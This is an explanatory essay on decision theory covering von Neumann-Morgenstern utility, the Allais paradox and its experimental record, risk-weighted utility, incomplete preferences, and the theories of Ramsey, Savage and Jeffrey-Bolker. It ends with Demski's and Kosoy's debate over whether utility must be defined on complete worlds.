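$$v(o) = u(o)\,v(b) + (1 - u(o))\,v(w) = v(w) + \big(v(b) - v(w)\big)\,u(o).$$

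So $v$ is $u$ multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Conversely, every function of that form represents the same preferences, because the same change applies to every average and preserves their order. Mathematicians call this uniqueness up to positive linear transformation.

The traveller's utilities for A, B and C could also be 70, 50 and 20. The flight then scores 55 and the train 50, so the flight still ranks higher. Squaring her original utilities was harmless when only the ranking counted, but now it is an error. The squares, 1, 0.36 and 0, imply that she would give up the dinner for an even chance of the ceremony, which she refuses to do.

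Utility is therefore measured on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. The step from dinner to ceremony is two-thirds the size of the step from absence to dinner (0.4 against 0.6, or 20 against 30), whichever numbers the theorist uses. The ratio of the ceremony's utility to the dinner's, however, changes with the zero point. For this reason, Lara Buchak denies in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory* that the zero is a real fact about the agent.

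The traveller's preferences determine the spacing of the utility scale only once the theorist has decided to represent them as an expectation. If $EU$ ranks the gambles correctly, so does its cube, although the cube is not in general an expectation. A theorist who wanted only to rank gambles could therefore use either, and would have only an ordinal scale. HET Website's *The Early Debates* warns for this reason against taking the numbers as a measure of preference.

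### Attitude to risk and strength of preference

Suppose two travellers both settle on 0.6. Dora thinks the value of the dinner is six-tenths of the way from missing the wedding to seeing the ceremony, and she is neutral about risk. Eve thinks it is only halfway, but she dislikes risk and won't give up a sure dinner for even odds of seeing the ceremony. If they also agree about every other gamble, the theorem gives them the same utility function.

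Suppose a person's utility for $x$ pounds is $\sqrt{x}$. A coin toss for £100 or nothing has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, the same as a certain £25, although the toss pays £50 on average. Economists call this person risk-averse. Her utility function is concave, meaning that each extra pound adds less utility. She might have these preferences because a second £50 would do less for her than the first, or because she hates gambling even though she values every pound the same. The curvature reflects the combined effect of both attitudes, and choices between gambles cannot separate them within this theory.

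In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against several resulting fallacies. One is to count risk twice, by arguing that the traveller should prefer the dinner to a 0.6 chance of the ceremony because the two have the same expected utility and the dinner is safer. Her answer of 0.6 already reflects any caution she has, and she has said that she is indifferent. Another is to conclude, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, that she would gain more by going from absence to dinner than from dinner to ceremony, which is true of Dora but false of Eve. The numbers also do not show whether the traveller wants to see the ceremony more than another guest does, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. Luce and Raiffa also objected to treating the utilities as the cause of the preferences, the confusion that Hausman finds among students.

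Stefánsson quotes Ken Binmore's reply to the complaint about gambling, which is that the reduction assumption already excludes anyone who likes or dislikes the act of gambling itself. For everyone else, Binmore thinks, utilities found from gambles can help explain choices that involve no risk. But this reply limits what the theory covers. Stefánsson thinks its defenders must either admit that it cannot represent attitudes to risk as such or accept that its utilities have little bearing on choices without risk.

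Another difficulty is that if concavity has to explain all caution about money, a little caution over small sums implies an enormous amount over large ones. Matthew Rabin showed this in 2000, and Stefánsson goes through the reasoning. If someone with a concave utility function turns down an even chance of losing \$10 or winning \$11, the eleven dollars she might gain must be worth no more to her in total than the ten she might lose. The eleventh extra dollar is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the tenth-to-last dollar she already has. If she would also turn down the bet when \$21 richer, the thirty-second extra dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much as the eleventh. If she keeps turning the bet down as she gets richer, the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 1/2,000 of its original level by the 880th. Rabin's theorem implies that a person who always refuses an even chance of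 losing \$100 or winning \$105 must also refuse an even chance of losing \$2,000 or winning any sum at all.

People refuse small bets of this kind, but few would refuse every bet that could lose them \$2,000. So concave utility for wealth is a poor explanation of everyday caution. The argument doesn't directly challenge the axioms, since an agent who ignores small risks, or whose outcomes are defined by more than her total wealth, can still satisfy them. Maurice Allais had already raised a more direct objection to the axioms.

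### The Allais choices

Allais, a French economist, published his example in 1953. It consists of two choices, which are easiest to picture as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, each equally likely to be drawn. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Option 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
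| Option 4 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

People first choose between option 1, which pays 100 million for certain, and option 2, which pays 500 million with probability 0.1, 100 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. Then they choose between option 3, which has a 0.11 chance of 100 million, and option 4, which has a 0.1 chance of 500 million. Many take options 1 and 4. They do not want to risk a certain fortune in the first choice, but in the second they will most likely get nothing anyway, so a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize looks like a good exchange.

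No utility function allows this. Preferring option 1 to option 2 requires

$$u(100) > 0.1\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.1\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Preferring option 4 to option 3 requires

$$0.1\,u(500) + 0.9\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(100) + 0.89\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ gives exactly the opposite of the previous inequality. The contradiction holds whatever the three utilities are, so it does not help to suppose that people are very fond of money or terrified of getting none.

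The table shows that the independence axiom has failed. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under options 1 and 2, and the same under options 3 and 4, so the axiom requires people to ignore those tickets when choosing within each pair. Without that column, options 1 and 3 are identical, and so are options 2 and 4.

### What people choose in experiments

For decades economists regarded the Allais pattern as one of the firmest results about human choice. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reached a different verdict after re-analysing 81 experiments from 29 studies. They call the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". An earlier manuscript of the review, with 83 experiments and 9,152 observations, gives the results one by one. They include several versions that John Conlisk ran in 1989 and an experiment that Baillon and colleagues published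 in 2016:

| Experiment | People | Chose options 1 and 4 | Chose options 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, imaginary millions, gambles described in stages | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Conlisk, small real prizes | 49 | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Baillon and colleagues, small real prizes | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

The probabilities in the last row differ from Allais's, so its columns show the equivalent patterns. Choosing options 2 and 3 also violates independence, but in the opposite direction from choosing 1 and 4. Across the whole collection, most people's answers were consistent with expected utility. Among the rest, the Allais pattern was about three times as common as its opposite when the prizes were imaginary, and slightly less common when they were real.

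Several features of Allais's original questions make his result more likely. Replacing option 1 with option 2 moves 0.11 of probability away from the middle prize, sending 0.1 to the top prize and only 0.01 to nothing. When experimenters divide the 0.11 evenly, the opposite pattern tends to be more common. Describing the options as plain lists of probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, raises the share of Allais answers by 13.5 percentage points in the review's main model. Blavatskyy and colleagues also find that the Allais pattern becomes more common as real prizes grow. Nobody has offered experimental subjects a real choice between one million dollars and five million, so experiments with small real prizes may understate how common the pattern would be with a real fortune.

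A related example from Allais, the common ratio effect, has caused a separate dispute. In the best-known version, people choose first between \$3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of \$4,000, and then between a 25% chance of \$3,000 and a 20% chance of \$4,000. The second choice divides both probabilities in the first by four, which cannot reverse the preference of someone who maximizes expected utility. Yet many people choose the certain \$3,000 first and then the 20% chance of \$4,000.

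Careless mistakes could produce the same result. If someone slightly prefers the certain \$3,000, dividing the probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, which makes a mistaken choice more likely. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, therefore asked 900 people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic preference of the kind Allais described.

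In a reply, *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue that valuations can mislead too. They propose counting an effect only when people choose the safe option more than half the time in the first pair and less than half the time in the second, a pattern that slips alone should not produce. By this stricter test, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In a second reply, *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices eleven times, and timed their decisions. People decide faster when one option is clearly better for them, so the times help to separate preferences from slips. The method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases, and both of Allais's effects appeared often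 among those preferences.

So noise does not explain all the violations, but they depend heavily on the numbers in the question. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan and colleagues tested 2,102 people on 20 combinations of probabilities. They found the classic effects near the classic values. Over much of the remaining range, the pattern from Allais's hundred-ticket lottery reversed, and people often preferred a mixture of a certain prize and a gamble to either one alone. Leading rivals to expected utility, which were designed around Allais's examples, predict this combination of results no better than expected utility does.

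The usual explanation, that people find certainty attractive, is open to doubt. Stecher and colleagues (2020) report experiments in which an aversion to receiving nothing explained the choices better. Assigning a very low utility to receiving nothing cannot produce the pattern, as the algebra shows, so the expected-utility formula cannot represent this aversion.

### Whether the Allais choosers are making a mistake

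None of this settles whether people ought to obey independence. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, gave the Allais answers himself. Stefánsson recounts that Savage then decided he had made a mistake and corrected it. With the tickets laid out in columns, it is hard to say why tickets 12–100 should matter. Other people look at the same table and keep their answers, and there is no agreed method for telling which of them have erred. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of identifying risky choices that people could improve, and the three picked out different choices.

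Defenders of independence also make a practical argument, that violating it can lose a person money. Let $G$ be a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Option 3 is then a 0.11 chance of 100 million, and option 4 is a 0.11 chance of $G$. Suppose someone prefers option 4 to option 3 but would rather have 100 million for certain than $G$. She starts with option 3 and pays a small fee to exchange it for option 4. If she wins the 0.11 draw, she pays another fee to exchange $G$ for 100 million, so she has paid twice to get what option 3 would have given her. If she loses the draw, she has paid one fee and gets nothing, which is also what option 3 would have given her. An Allais chooser who prefers $G$ to the certain 100 million doesn't lose money this way, but her choice of option 1 over option 2 then violates independence and exposes her to a similar loss.

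A critic can reply that this person should anticipate the second exchange and stick to her plan. The defender then has to show that rationality forbids doing so. That is a claim about planning over time, and it is not among the four axioms.

Buchak defends the Allais choosers in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). On her account, a rational person settles three things. She decides how good each outcome is and how likely it is, and she also decides how much the better possibilities should count against the worse ones. Expected utility theory leaves her no say about the last of these, because it makes the weight of each outcome equal to its probability. Buchak gives it a function of its own, $r$, and calls the result risk-weighted expected utility. With the outcomes arranged from worst, $x_1$, to best, $x_n$,

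$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_i \text{ or better})\big)\,\big(u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big).$$

The agent is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, so she counts it in full. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of getting at least that much. If $r(p) = p$, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have $r(p) = p^2$, which gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

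Suppose a person with this $r$ has utilities 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, 100 million and 500 million. Option 1 is worth 1. Option 2 is worth $0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.1^2 \times 1 = 0.9901$. Option 3 is worth $0.11^2 = 0.0121$, and option 4 is worth $0.1^2 \times 2 = 0.02$. She chooses options 1 and 4 without contradicting herself. Buchak's theory can also separate Dora from Eve, because it represents Eve's dislike of risk in $r$ and leaves her utility for the dinner at one half. But it loses the protection against paying twice that independence provides.

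Another response is to keep the choices but describe the outcomes differently. Getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune hurts more than getting nothing when that was likely anyway. If "nothing" and "nothing, with disappointment" are different outcomes, they can have different utilities. The two inequalities then no longer contradict each other, because they don't involve the same three numbers.

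Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, take this idea further with an example from Peter Diamond. A hospital has one kidney, and two patients, Ann and Bob, need it equally and have an equal right to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it to either patient outright. But the expected utility of the toss is an average of the utilities of the two outcomes, so it cannot exceed both. Buchak's formula has the same limit. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened. Bob's death is less bad if he had a fair chance, just as winning nothing is worse for someone who could have won a fortune. They therefore allow an agent to have preferences about what could have happened. This does not rescue independence, and they do not intend it to. They hold that a rational agent need not maximize expected utility in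 von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, although she can still maximize the more general quantity that Richard Jeffrey called desirability.

But finer descriptions can be used to excuse any preference. Johanna Thoma, in another handbook chapter named *Decision Theory*, gives the example of an agent who prefers $b$ to $a$, $c$ to $b$, and $a$ to $c$. We can remove this cycle by calling the first $a$ "option $a$ when the alternative is $b$" and the second "option $a$ when the alternative is $c$". If we define new outcomes for every awkward preference, the axioms no longer rule out any preferences.

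Philosophers have proposed limits on when two outcomes count as different. Broome would count them as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit would require them to differ in some quality that the agent cares about, and James Dreier would require that she actually prefers one in some circumstances. Broome's rule does the most to prevent abuse, but it requires a prior judgment about which preferences are reasonable, and the axioms were supposed to work without one. Describing outcomes more finely also creates a problem for the proof above, which requires preferences over every gamble that the outcomes can form. One of those gambles gives "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" with probability 1, and it is hard to say what choosing it would mean when no fortune was on offer.

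### Preferences with gaps

Completeness has drawn less criticism than independence, though Robert Aumann doubted in 1962 that rationality requires it. The theorem requires a preference between every possible pair of gambles, including pairs that no one will ever face, and Aumann thought an honest person might have no answer to some of them. Stefánsson contrasts this with Itzhak Gilboa's defence of the axiom, that a person facing a decision has to choose something. That is true, but she may pick an option without thinking it at least as good as the others.

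We can detect gaps in a person's preferences by slightly improving one option. Suppose the traveller cannot say whether she prefers the dinner to a 0.65 chance of the ceremony. If she were indifferent, raising the chance to 0.66 would make her prefer the gamble. If she still cannot say, she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. She might, for example, take the gamble when the chance is above 0.8, take the dinner when it is below 0.5, and have no view in between.

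No single utility function can represent her, because any value for the dinner would make her indifferent at one probability and decided at all others. A set of functions can. Keep A at 1 and C at 0, and include every function that puts B somewhere from 0.5 to 0.8. She finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as much expected utility under every function in the set:

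$$X \succsim Y \ \text{ exactly when } \ EU_u(X) \geq EU_u(Y) \text{ for every } u \text{ in the set.}$$

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences have a representation of this kind if they satisfy the other axioms, with continuity restated so that it does not presuppose completeness. Aumann had proved a weaker result, in which a single function gives a higher expected utility to whichever gamble the agent strictly prefers. Because Aumann's function also assigns numbers to gambles she cannot compare, a higher number for one gamble does not show that she prefers it.

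For this traveller, a flight with a 0.85 chance of arriving in time beats the train under every function. The actual flight has a 0.7 chance, so it beats the train if the dinner is worth 0.6 but loses if the dinner is worth 0.75. Her preferences therefore do not determine which ticket is better, and she may reasonably buy either.

A series of such choices can leave her worse off. She might exchange her flight for the train, and later exchange the train for a flight with only a 0.6 chance of arriving in time, with no preference between the options in either exchange. Her final ticket would then be worse than her first under every function in the set. She could prevent this by refusing anything worse than what she has already given up, but she would have to remember her earlier choices, which an agent with complete preferences never needs to do.

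## Utility when probabilities are not given

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to gambles whose probabilities are given. The traveller's flight had a 0.3 chance of meeting a storm, but a real traveller has only a forecast, the look of the sky and her memory of past flights, and must judge the chance herself. If she takes the train, an observer cannot tell whether she thinks a storm is likely or would hate to miss the wedding. Several theorems show how to work out her probabilities and utilities from her preferences. They differ in what she has to rank and in how fully her rankings determine these numbers.

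### Ramsey's neutral proposition

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure how strongly a person believes something by how far the person would act on it. He rejected feelings of conviction as a measure because people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of. Suppose a walker at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right, and sees someone across the fields who could tell him. Reaching the right place is worth 10 to him and reaching the wrong one is worth 0. If he would accept trouble worth at most 3 to go and ask, his degree of belief that his road is right is 0.7, because asking removes a 0.3 chance of losing 10.

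This calculation requires the walker's utilities. Ramsey thought that bets for money could measure them only roughly, because extra money matters less to people who have more of it and because some people enjoy betting while others dislike it. He instead started from a proposition whose truth does not in itself matter to the agent. He called such a proposition ethically neutral, although it has nothing to do with ethics. Bradley (2004) reconstructs the method in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* in four steps, applied here to the traveller.

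1. Find a neutral proposition that she considers as likely as not. She doesn't care how a certain coin lands. She prefers the ceremony to missing the wedding, but she is indifferent between "ceremony if heads, absence if tails" and "absence if heads, ceremony if tails". If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first offer, so her degree of belief in heads is 1/2.
2. Use the coin to compare differences in value. Suppose she is indifferent between "$\alpha$ if heads, $\delta$ if tails" and "$\beta$ if heads, $\gamma$ if tails". Since heads and tails count equally, $\alpha + \delta = \beta + \gamma$, so $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ by as much as $\gamma$ exceeds $\delta$.
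3. Build a scale. Set the ceremony at 1 and absence at 0. Anything she likes exactly as much as "ceremony if heads, absence if tails" gets 0.5. The midpoint between that and the ceremony gets 0.75, and so on, until the marks are close enough together to place the dinner at 0.6.
4. Measure her other beliefs. Suppose that, with no official figure for the chance of a storm, she is indifferent between the train and the flight. Her degree of belief that there will be no storm is then

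$$\frac{u(\text{dinner}) - u(\text{absence})}{u(\text{ceremony}) - u(\text{absence})} = \frac{0.6 - 0}{1 - 0} = 0.6.$$

The method assumes that she maximizes expected utility. Ramsey admitted this, and compared his theory of human action to Newtonian mechanics, which is useful even though physicists know it is false. Bradley defends him by arguing that nobody can measure anything without some theory of it, but the method still cannot justify the theory it assumes.

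Ramsey also needed a strong assumption to prove that these degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. He assumed that for every level of value, there is a possible world at that level with a storm and another without one. Bradley shows that this is inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework, and replaces it with the assumption that for any two propositions $P$ and $Q$, some further circumstance would make $P$ exactly as good as $Q$. For example, a storm would be as good as a fine day if it delayed the wedding until the traveller arrived.

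### Savage's states, acts and outcomes

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) has had far more influence than Ramsey's sketch. Savage separated what the agent is unsure about (states) from what she cares about (outcomes). A state is a way the world might be that she cannot control, and an event is a set of states. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Taking the flight, for instance, assigns attending the ceremony to states without a storm and missing it to states with one.

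Savage required preferences over acts to be complete and transitive, and required the agent to prefer some act to another. His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, concerns four acts of this form:

| Act | If $E$ happens | If $E$ does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | $X$ | $Z$ |
| $g$ | $Y$ | $Z$ |
| $f'$ | $X$ | $W$ |
| $g'$ | $Y$ | $W$ |

An agent who finds $f$ at least as good as $g$ must also find $f'$ at least as good as $g'$. The two acts in each pair differ only if $E$ happens, and they differ in the same way in both pairs. This requirement is Savage's counterpart to independence, and the Allais choosers violate it too, since tickets 12–100 correspond to the right-hand column.

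Two more axioms let an observer infer beliefs from bets. One requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order whichever event has happened. The other requires that her choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize. If she would rather bet on a storm than on a coin landing heads to win a weekend in Paris, she considers the storm more likely, and she should make the same choice when the prize is a bicycle.

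The last axiom ensures that the observer can divide the states finely enough to turn these comparisons into numbers. Ten tosses of a coin have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the traveller finds them equally likely, and would rather bet on a storm than on 409 of them, but would rather bet on 410 of them than on a storm. Her probability for a storm is then about 0.4, and more tosses would make the figure more exact. Once every event has a probability, each act amounts to a gamble, and the utilities follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies his axioms maximizes expected utility with a unique probability function and utilities on an interval scale.

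The sure-thing principle is plausible only if the agent's acts do not affect the probabilities of the states. Suppose the traveller divides the possibilities into "I catch the flight" and "I miss it", and considers sleeping late. In either state, she is better off with the extra sleep, so Savage's axioms favour sleeping late, although it makes her more likely to miss the flight. She could instead choose states that she cannot influence, such as heavy or light traffic. But Bradley's *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction* (2014) points out that to check that the states are independent of her acts, a theorist must already know some of her beliefs, which the theorem was supposed to reveal.

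Savage also needed constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. On his account, the traveller ranks the ceremony above the dinner if she prefers an act that gets her to the ceremony whatever happens to one that gets her to the dinner whatever happens. His theorem also requires her to rank every other possible assignment of outcomes to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with someone who likes lemonade better in hot weather. To keep the ranking of outcomes the same in every state, the theorist has to treat "lemonade in hot weather" as a separate outcome. But then there must be a constant act that provides lemonade in hot weather even in states where the weather is cold.

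Aumann raised this objection in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that such acts "serve something like construction lines in geometry", and that a person can judge how attractive one would be even if nobody could perform it. Bradley thinks Savage underestimates the problem. Someone buying life insurance cares whether the money arrives while he is alive, so one of his outcomes is "the policy pays and I am dead". No act could have that outcome in a state where he is alive. Savage also suggested that outcomes are ultimately experiences, which might be equally good whatever caused them. Bradley answers that even amusement is less desirable when a close friend has just died.

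### State-dependent utility

Even if an agent ranks all these acts and satisfies every axiom, her choices fix her probabilities only on the assumption that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose there are two states. An observer could describe her as giving each state a probability of 1/2 and using the same utility function $u$ in both. Or the observer could give the states probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and say that her utilities are $0.75u$ in the first and $1.5u$ in the second. Take an act $f$ whose outcomes have $u$-values of 10 and 0, and an act $g$ whose outcome has a value of 4 in either state:

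| Probabilities | Utilities of $f$ | Expected utility of $f$ | Utilities of $g$ | Expected utility of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 10, 0 | 5 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| 2/3, 1/3 | 7.5, 0 | 5 | 3, 6 | 4 |

The expected utilities agree for every other act as well, because $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.75 = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.5 = \tfrac{1}{2}$. In general, an observer can replace the probabilities $P$ with any others, $\tilde{P}$, that give every state some chance, provided the utilities in each state $s$ change to

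$$\tilde{u}_s = \frac{P(s)}{\tilde{P}(s)}\,u_s.$$

No choice among acts can show which description is correct. Savage's axioms ensure that she ranks outcomes in the same order in every state, but not that the differences between outcomes matter equally in every state.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives an example in which this matters. A man is paralysed and may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs \$10,000 and pays \$100,000 if he remains paralysed, so she would lose \$10,000 if he recovers and gain \$90,000 if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar would then be worth three times as much to her, her indifference implies that she thinks he has a 75% chance of recovery.

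Savage acknowledged the problem in his correspondence with Aumann and wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along." Tsakas proposes avoiding it by adding a second uncertainty. Suppose the husband enters a trial with an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he received, so how much she values money in each case does not distort her bets about the treatment.

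Suppose her bets show a probability of 0.6 that he had the drug if he recovers, and 1/3 if he does not. With $r$ as her overall probability of recovery, the even chance of receiving the drug requires

$$0.6r + \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - r) = 0.5,$$

so $r = 0.625$. Her probability of recovery with the placebo is then $0.625 \times 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.5$, which is what she would have believed without the trial. The method still relies on an assumption, that she doesn't care about the treatment apart from its effect on his recovery. That would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects, but it is easier to accept than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not he recovers.

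Other proposals use an agent's power to influence the event, since the effort she would make to bring it about gives extra information. Jean Baccelli argues that a solution is possible even when she has no such influence. All these methods need more evidence than the choices among acts that Savage uses.

### Jeffrey's desirability

Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, does without the division into states, acts and outcomes. The agent ranks propositions, such as "I fly" or "there is a storm". An act is simply a proposition that she can make true. Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition its desirability, and made it an average over the ways the proposition could be true. If $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ are ways for $p$ to be true, exactly one of which holds whenever $p$ does, then

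$$Des(p) = \sum_i P(p_i \mid p)\,Des(p_i),$$

where $P(p_i \mid p)$ is the probability of $p_i$ given that $p$ is true.

One of Savage's examples of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that the value of a swim depends on what might follow from it, since the swimmer might get cramp and might then drown. Suppose that a swimmer with cramp has a 0.02 chance of drowning, and that drowning has a desirability of −1,000 while surviving the cramp has 0. Suppose also that the chance of cramp is 0.1 and that a swim without cramp has a desirability of 10. Then

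$$Des(\text{swim with cramp}) = 0.02 \times (-1000) + 0.98 \times 0 = -20,$$

$$Des(\text{swim}) = 0.1 \times (-20) + 0.9 \times 10 = 7.$$

A swim without cramp could be divided further in the same way. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who proved the theory's representation theorem in 1966, assumed that every proposition can be divided this way without end. On this assumption, there is no basic level of outcomes whose value is independent of what the agent believes.

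Bolker's theorem uses two axioms besides completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity. One of them, averaging, requires that if $p$ and $q$ cannot both be true and the agent prefers $p$ to $q$, then "$p$ or $q$" ranks between them. Averaging is weaker than independence and does not directly rule out the Allais choices.

The other axiom, impartiality, provides a test of equal probability. Suppose the agent is indifferent between $p$ and $q$ and prefers $r$ to both, and that no two of the three can be true together. If she is also indifferent between "$p$ or $r$" and "$q$ or $r$", then $p$ and $q$ must be equally probable, because combining $r$ with the less probable one would give a better chance of $r$. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition she uses, as long as she isn't indifferent between it and the other two. Jeffrey conceded that "the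 axiom is there because we need it".

His theory avoids the impossible acts in Savage's. The traveller never has to imagine a coin toss that decides the weather, because every proposition keeps the probability she already gives it. But this makes her probabilities and desirabilities harder to determine. Set the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0, and compare two descriptions of her:

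| | Reaches the ceremony | Does not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| First probability | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| First desirability | 2 | −1 |
| Second probability | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Second desirability | 1 | −2 |

Both descriptions can represent the same preferences, although in one she expects to miss the ceremony and in the other she expects to reach it. The product of each probability and its desirability is the same in both. Multiplying each original probability by $1 + Des/2$ and dividing each original desirability by the same factor extends the second description to all other propositions. This preserves the ranking as long as every original desirability is above −2.

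If Savage could assume that a prize was worth the same to her in either event, he could distinguish the two descriptions by asking which event she would rather have the prize depend on. Jeffrey's theory includes the proposition that she reaches the ceremony and wins a prize, but only with the probability she already gives it, so Jeffrey cannot add a new bet that gives her the prize if she reaches the ceremony. In his theory, the probabilities are unique only when desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, and Broome notes that nobody has clearly explained what such preferences are like.

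According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this looseness may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. The philosopher James Joyce considers the looseness a merit because he thinks reasonable conditions on preferences should not be enough to determine someone's beliefs. A theorist who wants unique probabilities can add the agent's judgments about which of two propositions is more likely.

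Another objection is that desirability can be a bad guide to choice. In Broome's example, you and your twin must each act nicely or nastily, and you know that you think alike. If both of you act nicely, you each get 5, and if both act nastily, you each get 1. If only one acts nastily, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you think there is a 0.9 chance that your twin will do the same as you. Then the desirability of acting nicely is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and that of acting nastily is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 7 = 1.6$. Yet your choice cannot affect your twin's, and whatever she does, you would gain by acting nastily. Most people conclude that a selfish person should act nastily, as Savage's theory recommends if your twin's choices are the states. Broome accepts this objection to using desirability as a guide to action, but still thinks desirability measures value, since you would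 be right to be pleased if you learned that you were going to act nicely.

### What a preference is about

The four theories give the traveller different things to rank:

| Theory | What she ranks | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Gambles with known probabilities | A 0.7 chance of the ceremony, otherwise absence |
| Ramsey | Whole courses of the world, and offers of them that depend on a proposition | The ceremony if the coin lands heads, absence if it lands tails |
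| Savage | Acts, which assign an outcome to each state | The ceremony in every state without a storm, absence in the rest |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Propositions | That she flies, or that there is a storm |

Only Jeffrey's theory includes a preference about the storm itself, as opposed to what she gets if there is one. Bradley's *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006) combines Jeffrey's approach with Savage's by adding conditional prospects, such as "if there is no storm, I reach the ceremony, and if there is one, I miss the wedding". Savage's acts are prospects of this form. The two theories' formulas do not conflict in Bradley's theorem, because a version of Savage's applies to conditional prospects and Jeffrey's applies to ordinary propositions. Preferences over this larger set of prospects again yield unique probabilities and an interval scale of utility.

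### Must utility belong to complete worlds?

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against what Demski calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe. Her utility function assigns a number to each configuration and must be computable, meaning a program could calculate each number to any desired accuracy in finite time. If she cares about beauty, the function has to calculate it from a description of particles.

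Demski gives an example of preferences that are easy to state but whose utility function is not computable. An agent has a button that she can press on any day, and the days never end. A world in which she eventually presses it is worth 10, and a world in which she never does is worth −10. A program could search a world day by day and output 10 when it found a press. In a world without a press, it would search forever, because however many days it had checked, she might still press the button later.

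In Jeffrey's theory, the agent needs only the probability $p$ that she will ever press the button, and doesn't have to evaluate complete worlds. The desirability of her situation is $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$. Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/2 that she never presses it, 1/4 that she first presses it on day one, 1/8 on day two, and so on. Her situation is then worth 0. After one day without a press, $p$ falls to 1/3 and the value to about −3.3. After two days, they fall to 1/5 and −6. She can do this arithmetic even though she could never calculate the utility of the whole future. Pressing the button is worth 10, so she would press it at once.

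Demski says the example does not solve the deeper problem of procrastination. An agent with a good reason to wait each day could keep believing that she will eventually press the button, yet never press it. Demski prefers a framework called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, but it does not rule this out.

In a review of Demski's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that it is a mistake to tie preferences to one theory of physics, because an agent's understanding of physics may change. But Kosoy thinks that Jeffrey's theory is only a hint of a solution, and that a full one would specify the language of the propositions, explain how their desirabilities change with observation, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. Kosoy also denies that a solution must give up utility functions, and cites infra-Bayesian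 physicalism, a framework that keeps them but replaces ordinary expectations with a different kind. The framework has drawbacks, including a restriction on which preferences it allows.

Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable ones first. Demski later explained that the computability requirement was partly a foil, and that the case for assigning beliefs and utilities to events instead of worlds does not depend on it.

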